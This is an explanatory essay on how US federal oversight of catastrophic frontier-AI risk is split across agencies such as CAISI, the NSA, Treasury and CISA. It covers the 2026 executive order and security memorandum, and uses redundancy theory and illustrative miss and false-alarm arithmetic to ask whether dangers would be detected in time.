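# Fragmented agency jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk and its effect on oversight

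## What fragmented jurisdiction is and what it means to detect a risk

Jurisdiction is fragmented when several government agencies each hold part of the legal authority over one subject. This is common in the United States. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) counts fifteen federal agencies with a part in food safety alone. Oversight of artificial intelligence is a newer case, shared by the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and several other bodies. Scholars have argued for more than fifty years about whether such arrangements waste effort or protect against mistakes. For catastrophic AI risks, the argument is mostly about whether anyone in government would notice the danger in time.

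The AI systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, for example through a pandemic weapon, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control over the system.

Suppose a company finishes a frontier model that can help a person with modest training design a dangerous pathogen. One government office has tested the model and found its biology scores a little high. A second has an intelligence report about a group that wants this kind of help. A third employs the scientists who could tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one. A fourth monitors orders for synthetic DNA. Only the fifth can delay the release, and it has heard nothing from the other four. Together the five offices have everything they need to detect the risk and act on it, but it is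 not clear which of them would notice it.

The risk may well go undetected even if no one is lazy or incompetent. Much depends on how the five jurisdictions fit together, and the word "fragmented" is too imprecise to describe that.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives standard definitions of three related terms in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for people who review federal programmes. Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, do similar things to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries. Duplication means that agencies or programmes do the same things, or provide the same services to the same people.

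If one AI oversight office tests models for hacking skill and another tests them for biology, oversight is fragmented but doesn't overlap. If both test for biology by different methods, they overlap. If both run the same biology test on the same model, they duplicate each other's work. GAO treats the terms as points on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication. A single field can also show all three at once. In another report, GAO described federal broadband efforts across 15 agencies and more than 130 programmes as fragmented and overlapping, with potential duplication.

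GAO wrote these definitions for auditing, with money and service in mind. Its full definition of fragmentation requires that "opportunities exist to improve service delivery", so an arrangement that already works perfectly well would not count. This condition makes the definition awkward to use when studying whether division helps or hurts. The first half of the definition, several agencies in one broad area, is neutral and therefore more useful. GAO acknowledges that involving several agencies can be appropriate or beneficial when a task is complex or very large.

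These terms all describe having too many agencies, but there can also be a gap. Law professor Jacob Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) uses "jurisdictional overlap" for a field where two agencies both have authority and "underlap" for one where neither does. For detection, a gap is a risk that no agency has both the duty and the power to examine. An agency that is allowed but not required to test a model can skip the test without breaking any rule. An agency ordered to watch for AI-designed pathogens can do little more than read what the companies publish if it has no access to their models.

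Agencies can have overlapping authority and still leave gaps. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, shows that a legislature dividing a field between two agencies decides separately whether their authority is exclusive or shared and whether their powers together cover the whole field. Two of the four possible schemes leave a gap, and in one of those two the agencies also overlap. American financial regulation is the standard illustration. Critics have called it redundant, because several federal regulators may supervise one institution or product, and also woefully inadequate, because, as Freeman and Rossi report, certain firms that were not banks escaped regulation altogether.

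The limits of a jurisdictional gap are usually unclear too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, but in 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act differently. Congress hadn't changed the statute, yet the ruling turned an apparent gap into a potential overlap between the EPA, which regulates car emissions, and the highway safety agency, which regulates fuel economy. Gersen remarks that doubt about whether two agencies have authority is closely related to doubt about whether neither does. AI is likely to raise plenty of both kinds of doubt because it is newer than most of the statutes that define agencies' powers.

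### Three dimensions of authority

Two people can agree that a system is fragmented and still have opposite complaints about it. *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) offers a clear way to sort out such disagreements by dividing jurisdiction into a subject, such as public health, and a function, which is what the agency does about that subject. It lists nine functions, including funding, generating data, analysing information, setting standards, inspecting and enforcing. Two agencies overlap only where they share both a subject and a function. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, both deal with building on wetlands, but the Corps issues the permits and the EPA has only a limited power to override it. If we looked only at the subject, they would appear to do the same job.

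Authority can range from centralised to decentralised, from overlapping to distinct, and from coordinated to independent. People use "fragmented" to describe problems on any of these three dimensions.

Merging agencies can leave overlapping responsibilities inside the new agency. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department, partly to eliminate overlap. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2013) points out that the new department would have had four divisions with seemingly overlapping responsibilities. For example, its small-business and statistics divisions could both have claimed responsibility for statistics about small businesses. The word "fragmented" would have described six separate agencies before the merger, and could still have described the divisions of a single department after it.

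Federal land and the wildlife on it differ in how much agency jurisdictions overlap. The Park Service, the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management each manage their own land and have little say over land managed by others. Several federal bodies and the states share authority over wildlife. Both arrangements involve many agencies, but if the agency responsible for a piece of land misses something, no other agency has the job of catching it, whereas several agencies may be looking at the same animal.

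Complaints about coordination can also be opposites: agencies may work together too little, or be unable to act without each other's approval. GAO's 2008 review of food safety found "ineffective coordination" among other problems, even though Freeman and Rossi quote a newspaper's count of 71 agreements between agencies on the subject. A power line across federal land may have the reverse problem, since numerous regulators and land managers may have to approve it and any one of them can stop it.

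The best position on each dimension may also vary by function. Camacho and Glicksman would centralise data collection on food risks, because separate collections are hard to combine when investigators need to trace an outbreak. They would leave the analysis decentralised, because different agencies may see different things in the same data. For geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, they lean towards central control of research and deployment, with overlapping authority as a safety net and international coordination. They argue from institutional design and say that good empirical evidence on the trade-offs is lacking, so their scheme is better at describing an arrangement than at predicting how well it will work. The scheme still allows for options beyond a choice between one agency and many, such as a government putting all its testing of frontier models in one office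 and having five offices analyse the results.

### The four steps of detection

Detecting a danger requires people not only to run tests but also to look for the danger, recognise the signals, and put separate signals together. Detection also requires that the finding reach someone who can act on it.

In the pathogen example, looking means running a biology test on the model, which requires access, staff and a reason to run it. A test of the model's hacking skill, however thorough, would not reveal this risk. Overlapping jurisdiction can help at this step, since a second agency may catch what the first one missed. Recognizing the risk takes a biologist, because a score a few points above the last model's may mean nothing, or it may mean that the model has answered the one question that normally stops an amateur.

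A divided system is most obviously vulnerable at the third step. Suppose that before any evidence comes in, the odds that this model is about to enable an attack are 1 to 100, and that the test score and the intelligence report are independent pieces of evidence that each multiply those odds by ten. An office that has only one of them should put the odds at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. An office that has both should put the odds at even. Two sensible officials who each have one piece of evidence could therefore both decide that the matter can wait, when a single official with both pieces would act immediately.

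Detecting a risk also requires warning the right person in time. If an analyst fully understands the danger but their memo reaches the White House a week after the model's release, they have not detected it in any useful sense.

Because every step has to work, the whole process is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each of four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the process succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. If officials put the signals together only 20 per cent of the time, even perfect testing cannot raise the total above 20 per cent. A reform can therefore improve one step a great deal and hardly change the result, or improve one step while damaging another. For example, adding an agency gives the government another chance to notice evidence, but also creates another office where a piece of evidence can get stuck.

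### Misses, false alarms and rare events

Detection fails when an office does not report a real danger (a miss) or reports one that does not exist (a false alarm). With any given test, the office has to choose how worrying a result must be before it reports a danger. Setting that threshold higher usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, and setting it lower does the opposite.

If a cautious office reviews a thousand models, ten of them dangerous, and flags nine of the ten along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. If the office tires of complaints and raises its threshold, so that it flags only half of the dangerous models and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the number of alarms falls to about 15, and a third of them are real. The office looks more professional, but it now misses five dangerous models instead of one.

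The cautious office is better up to a point, because a miss could mean a pandemic while a false alarm means a delayed product. But officials who have sat through fifty empty warnings will skim the next one, so false alarms at the start of the chain can lead to misses at the end.

Agencies ordinarily learn how strict to be by making mistakes and correcting them, but with catastrophic risks they get very little evidence of their mistakes. If an office holds back a harmless model, the absence of harm looks the same as successful prevention. It may also approve a dangerous model and see no harm for years, until somebody misuses it.

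A record without catastrophes is therefore much weaker evidence of good detection than it seems. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a model appears which will cause a catastrophe unless the government catches it. A good system catches 95 per cent of such models and a poor one catches half. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 98 per cent under the good system and 78 per cent under the poor one. Someone who initially thought the two systems equally likely should, after ten such years, be only 56 per cent confident that the system is the good one. After thirty years the figure is still only about 66 per cent. The inputs are invented, but any numbers that make catastrophes rare will give a similar answer.

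Divided jurisdiction makes the record even harder to interpret. Gersen notes that politicians often observe a single result, a success or a failure, that several agencies produced together. All five offices can claim credit for a decade without a disaster, and each can blame the other four if one happens.

The individual steps are easier to check than the final outcome. An auditor can secretly add a model with a known dangerous ability to those an office tests and see whether the office flags it. The auditor can also give each of two agencies half of a warning and time how long the full warning takes to reach someone with the power to act. Staff who suspect a drill may behave better than usual, so the results may somewhat overstate their normal performance, but auditors can run drills every month.

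## Which US agencies oversee frontier AI

No US statute makes one agency responsible for determining whether a frontier model is dangerous. The current division of responsibilities comes mostly from two documents that President Trump signed in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers models that are good at hacking and how to defend computer networks against them. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

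Trump gave the new tasks to existing offices, some of which were new to AI policy. Treasury had done very little on AI policy six months earlier, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Treasury's role grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks the same day.

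The order provided no new money, so agencies have to pay for its tasks from existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of those agencies had recently shrunk. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had lost nearly all its senior career officials by the time of the order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

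Eight bodies held the main pieces of the work in early December 2026:

| Body | Assigned task | Legal power | Staff and money | Where the task comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models for national-security risks, including hacking and biology | None to demand a model or delay a release; relies on voluntary agreements | $10 million a year and no permanent director, per ABC News | Commerce's own mandate; under the order, CAISI's parent body has only a consulting role |
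| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps build a classified hacking benchmark; decides which models are "covered frontier models"; helps companies protect their models | Can designate a model, but designation does not oblige the company to do anything | Few cuts, but a purge of its leaders in 2025, per the Brennan Center | Order 14409 and NSPM-11 |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps build the benchmark and design the framework for early access to models | Works with AI companies by agreement | No specific request for 2027 clearinghouse funds, per the Congressional Research Service | Order 14409 |
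| CISA (Homeland Security) | Directs civilian network defence; helps build the benchmark and design the framework | Can bind civilian federal agencies, but not AI companies | Lost about a third of its staff; the White House proposed a further $700 million cut, per the Brennan Center | Order 14409 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Administers export controls; no task in either June document | Can restrict foreign access to technology, including a model | No money or staff from either June document | Export-control law |
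| Energy Department and its laboratories | Apply AI to national security; help companies secure models; help plan high-security computing and a test range | None over the release of a model | 17 laboratories, some with classified facilities and weapons scientists, per Horizon | NSPM-11 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on the benchmark, designations, clearinghouse and network defence | Advisory | A few dozen staff, per Horizon | Mainly Order 14409 |
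| Director of National Intelligence | Leads collection and analysis on foreign AI; helps set test methods for national-security systems; heads the "super intelligence" task force | Sets intelligence priorities; none over the release of a model | Draws on the intelligence agencies; no dedicated money in the memorandum | NSPM-11 and Trump's announcement of October 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security stands out because it has forced a company to withdraw access to a frontier model. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models. Yet Trump gave the bureau no task in either document, and the offices assigned to test models cannot stop a release.

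The Energy Department's weapons laboratories employ people who could judge the quality of a model's answers about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the order assigns the department no duties, although the responsible agencies may bring in others "as appropriate".

### How the executive order works

Trump gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a benchmark and design a framework. The agencies were Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence secretary) and CISA (acting for the homeland security secretary). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts here through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The three agencies did not have to follow these officials' advice.

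The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. The three agencies build and maintain it, and they may share results with developers. They also need a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. He does not have to consult Treasury or Commerce.

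"Such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or ruling on a particular model. Horizon takes it to mean the second, but the NSA decides either way. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model with alarming knowledge of pathogens but ordinary hacking skills would fall below the threshold.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company could, for example, use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers had a similar tool. According to the Brennan Center, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days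 for review, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would stifle innovation.

All of this is voluntary. The order bars agencies from treating the framework as authority to require a licence or permit. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the testers and the company still disagreed about the results. The order does not address either case, and on its face the company could go ahead. The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage may be incomplete if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

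The order also does not specify who runs the framework once it exists. Treasury, the NSA and CISA design it, but developers then deal with "the Federal Government". This omission left room for a different department to take over the daily work without any change to the order.

Most of the order's remaining tasks concern defence against hackers. Treasury leads the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, verifies them and helps distribute fixes. CISA issues directives to civilian agencies and helps local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain defensive tools. This work could produce evidence about new models, even though it does not involve testing them. If the clearinghouse suddenly received hundreds of serious flaws that people had found with one model, that would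 be evidence of what the model can do. The order does not require Treasury to report such a pattern to the people running the benchmark, although the NSA and CISA are involved in both the clearinghouse and the benchmark.

### What the national security memorandum adds

The main purpose of NSPM-11 is to get advanced AI into military and intelligence work faster. President Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

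Several of the new tasks concern detection. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Energy Department, the defence secretary and the intelligence director had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partners may share intelligence about threats, vet personnel and run red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. One aim is to prevent distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. The intelligence director must also prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. That information could reveal who wants a dangerous capability, which model tests cannot show.

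By the same date, the NSA's director and the intelligence director had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The memorandum requires national-security agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and that people can monitor and correct them. So the NSA has a reason to check whether a model obeys its operators as well as whether it can hack, but it has this reason as a representative of the buyers. An agency that finds a model unreliable can refuse to use it, but the memorandum contains no procedure for warning the public or delaying the model's commercial release.

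Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex may assign further tasks, so any public account of the NSA's and the intelligence director's duties is incomplete.

### CAISI and the return of the reviews to Commerce

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

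By late October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed an order Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That definition could matter more than the name, since what an agency may regulate can depend on how the law defines it.

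CAISI's leadership seems to have been too unstable for its work. A director appointed in April 2026 left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

The centre continued to work on risks beyond hacking. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. It has 600 questions about chemistry that people can use for good or ill. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the answers right. The best got about two-thirds. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still usually answered it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*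 (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. The partnership dates from February 2025, so the centre was already testing for weapons risks when Trump's order asked other agencies to build a benchmark for hacking.

After the order, it seemed CAISI might lose its central role in testing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the order for relying on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and leaving the government's established evaluators in a supporting role. OpenAI and others in the industry had also pressed for a civilian agency to lead.

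By October, however, the reviews were back in Commerce. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the department was managing the voluntary process and had already used it for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She relies on unnamed sources and does not say which office in Commerce does the work. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it could also be the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the same department. The difference is important because CAISI has the testers and the bureau has the power to restrict access.

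It is also unclear what the NSA still does. The order still lets its director decide which models are covered, and the NSA's AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations in June. Most likely, Commerce deals with the companies while the NSA contributes classified tests and designates the covered models, but no published document confirms this.

In November the Associated Press said, in the report that ABC News carried, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some observers think the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also get an alarming result to the president sooner. Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute findings that the technology industry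 dislikes.

### The "super intelligence" task force and the AI czar

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the named members is from Commerce, Treasury or CISA, though the list may be incomplete.

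Trump said the task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days to do its work, a period that ends in early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Kupor, a co-chair, told Curi that one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, but that it was too early to know what the task force would recommend. Although its purpose is coordination, the task force may therefore recommend that oversight stay divided, perhaps with clearer boundaries between agencies.

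Curi also calls Clayton the new AI czar, an informal American title for someone who coordinates a subject across agencies. She expects him to bring cohesion to a group with competing views on regulation, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. The title alone does not let him give orders to the Treasury or Commerce secretary. His influence will depend on his access to Trump and what the other departments choose to tell him.

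Clayton's two jobs could still help him connect separate signals. As intelligence director, he can learn that a hostile group wants help with a weapon, and as head of the task force, he has good reason to ask Commerce whether a new model could provide that help. In the pathogen example, he might then see both the intelligence report and the test score. There is no public evidence of a routine for sending him both, and because he is also responsible for the whole intelligence community, he may not have time to look for test scores himself.

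By 8 November Trump had formally established the task force, according to a White House statement reported by ABC News. He had also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The administration was relying heavily on the companies themselves. In September their leaders had signed a voluntary safety accord under which Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

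### The unpublished framework and the state laws

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still could not determine. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

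Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. People briefed by the White House told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. This excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". It is also unclear whether "national security risks" means only the hacking ability that the order's benchmark measures or something wider. If it is wider, the reviews might cover biological and chemical dangers after all.

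The companies saw a draft and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at a meeting in early August, according to a later *Scoop* (2026) from Axios. Some of them were working from memory. The same report found that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models had caused before release.

It is also unclear who the "trusted partners" are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments qualify, and Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them. The answer affects detection because Britain's own testing institute might notice something the Americans missed.

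Some secrecy is justified, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might be able to use the results. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. This seems a reasonable compromise. Publishing the names of the agencies responsible for each kind of test would not help anyone cheat, and it would let Congress see whether any risk had no agency assigned to it.

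Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how voluntary the system is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The Next Web describes a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge because the benchmarks and thresholds are secret. If companies feel compelled to take part, the government probably sees more models than the text of the order suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taken part, which could mean that they felt compelled or that they found the system useful.

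California and New York require some of what is voluntary at the federal level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law sets up a state programme for testing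 models, so both depend on what companies notice and disclose. California's emergency office is allowed, but not required, to pass incident reports to the federal government.

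## How several independent checkers change the odds

More than one US office can look for the same danger in the same frontier model. CAISI and the NSA both work on tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department's laboratories employ scientists who could repeat CAISI's work on weapons. Political scientists have argued since 1969 that this kind of duplication can be worth paying for, because two unreliable checkers can be much more reliable together than either is alone if they make different mistakes.

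### Landau's defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by describing an emergency landing. His plane had a faulty rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau wrote that the airliner was reliable because it was "a very redundant system". He was arguing against a doctrine in public administration that treated all duplication as waste. An organisation with no duplicates works only if every part works.

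Landau took the theory from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a working computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer explains in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that von Neumann's solution was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau concluded that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". Each extra duplicate costs about as much as the last but divides the remaining chance of total failure again.

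He also thought that organisations need duplicates to notice their mistakes. With only the minimum number of parts, he wrote in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), "error could not be detected". Acquisition Talk gives the example of the Defense Department, which was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch and learned how excessive this was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. AI testing has the same problem. If only one office tests a model and it reports that the model is harmless, nobody can tell from the report alone whether the office did a good job.

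### Bendor's transit systems

Bendor (1980), in *Redundancy in Public Transit*, tested Landau's idea on buses and trains. He expected overlapping transit services to make a city's transport more reliable, and competing planners to search harder for alternatives.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran rapid rail. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Bendor found that the two together were more reliable than either alone because they were almost completely independent, so a breakdown in one did not impair the other. In 1989, an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* reports that many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay, and stresses that the tunnel had a great deal of unused capacity. Managers trying to improve efficiency might well have treated that capacity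 as waste.

Washington, D.C. had a single agency for both buses and trains, and it did better than Bendor expected, which he credited largely to a conservative technical design. A government can therefore get some of the benefits of redundancy by building one system carefully. But Washington's managers neglected their old and ailing buses, which suggests that a single AI agency might also neglect its less fashionable risks.

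These cases support Landau, but they involve failures that everyone can see. A passenger whose train hasn't come knows to look for a bus. An agency that misses the danger in a model issues the same reassuring report as it would for a harmless one, so nobody knows to call in the backup. For redundancy to help with AI testing, the second agency has to test the model whether or not the first appears to have failed.

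### The arithmetic of misses and false alarms

Bendor later explained the arithmetic using a car's brakes, in an example quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

Suppose each of n agencies misses a dangerous model with probability m. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one agency doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the probability that all of them miss it is m^n.

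Adding agencies also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of n agencies independently has probability f of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance that none of them flags it is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the government instead acts only when every agency raises the alarm, a single agency's miss is enough to let a dangerous model through. The overall chance of a miss is therefore 1 − (1 − m)^n, while the chance of a false alarm falls to f^n.

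The table below shows the results for three agencies if m is 0.3 and f is 0.1. The last two columns assume a thousand models, ten of them dangerous. The numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has published real miss rates for these agencies. The formulas also assume that an agency works just as hard when it knows others are checking.

| When the government acts | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless model | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 990 |
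|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency working alone raises the alarm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 99 |
| Any one of three raises the alarm | 0.027 | 0.271 | 0.3 | 268 |
| At least two of three raise the alarm | 0.216 | 0.028 | 2.2 | 28 |
| All three raise the alarm | 0.657 | 0.001 | 6.6 | 1 |

Three agencies can be far better or far worse than one at catching dangerous models, depending on how many of them must agree. Of the three rules, only von Neumann's majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms, but it still misses eight times as many dangerous models as the rule that lets any one agency raise the alarm.

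Switching from the majority rule to the any-one rule prevents about 1.9 misses and adds about 241 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 127 times as bad as a false alarm. A pandemic is surely more than 127 times as bad as a delayed product, so on these numbers the any-one rule looks right for catastrophic risks.

However, only about 10 of its 278 alarms would be real, and officials might well stop reading them. One remedy is for a single alarm to trigger a closer examination instead of an immediate delay. An expert panel would then study 278 models instead of a thousand. Even if the panel missed one in ten of the dangerous models that reached it, the whole arrangement would miss about 12 per cent of all dangerous models, compared with 30 per cent for one agency.

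### The Challenger launch and the number who must agree

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one, and a structure that prevents one error may encourage the other. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, used NASA's behaviour before and after the accident to extend Landau's theory to both kinds of error.

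If every reviewer must approve a shuttle launch, any one of them can stop it by raising the alarm. This rule leads to few disasters and many delays, and adding reviewers makes the agency safer. If a single approval is enough, an unsafe shuttle flies unless every reviewer objects, so adding reviewers increases the danger.

In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) describe how NASA dismantled its checks. During the Apollo moon programme, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel and ran independent tests, and a unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. To save money on the shuttle, NASA eliminated parallel development, analysis and testing. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned about the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but their warning never reached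 the NASA official who made the final decision.

Landau and Chisholm were arguing against the pursuit of efficiency, and the Apollo record is worse than their contrast implies. As they acknowledge, a fire on the ground killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967 despite all the checks. The Challenger warning failed at the last of the four steps of detection. The engineers had recognised the danger but could not get the finding to the person in charge, so more reviewers at their level would not have fixed the problem. If each of the four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an independent backup for one step raises the overall success rate only from 66 to 72 per cent, whereas a backup for every step raises it to 96 per cent.

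Economists have studied the same choice in deciding which projects an organisation should accept. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve a project alone, so a project that one unit rejects can still be accepted by another. Committees that require more than one approval but not unanimity fall between the two. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the harm from accepting bad projects, the harm from rejecting good ones and the cost of evaluation to derive the best size for each kind of organisation and the level of agreement a committee should require.

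The odds determine how many of the three illustrative agencies should have to agree. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by seven, because its probability is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a harmless one. Silence divides the odds by three, because its probability is 0.3 for a dangerous model and 0.9 for a harmless one. If 1 per cent of models are dangerous, three alarms raise the probability of danger to about 78 per cent, and two alarms with one silence raise it to 14 per cent. One alarm with two silences lowers it slightly, to about 0.8 per cent.

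An official who overrules a lone alarm therefore has a reasonable argument, although acting on the alarm is still right if a miss is more than 127 times as bad as a false alarm. The argument is much weaker if the agencies differ in skill. When the lone alarm about a pathogen comes from the only agency that employs biologists, the silence of the other two is very weak evidence against it.

Under the voluntary US framework, even three warnings would not stop a release. Someone else has to decide which warnings to believe, and that person has no backup. Downer describes how engineers face this problem with aircraft. In 1989 a British Midland jet with one failing engine crashed near Kegworth in England after the pilot shut down the working engine.

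### Shared blind spots

Everything so far rests on the assumption that the agencies make their mistakes independently. Engineers have often made the same assumption and been wrong. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. According to Downer, it passed control to an identical backup, which failed the same way milliseconds later. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings in the joint that failed, and the cold stiffened both.

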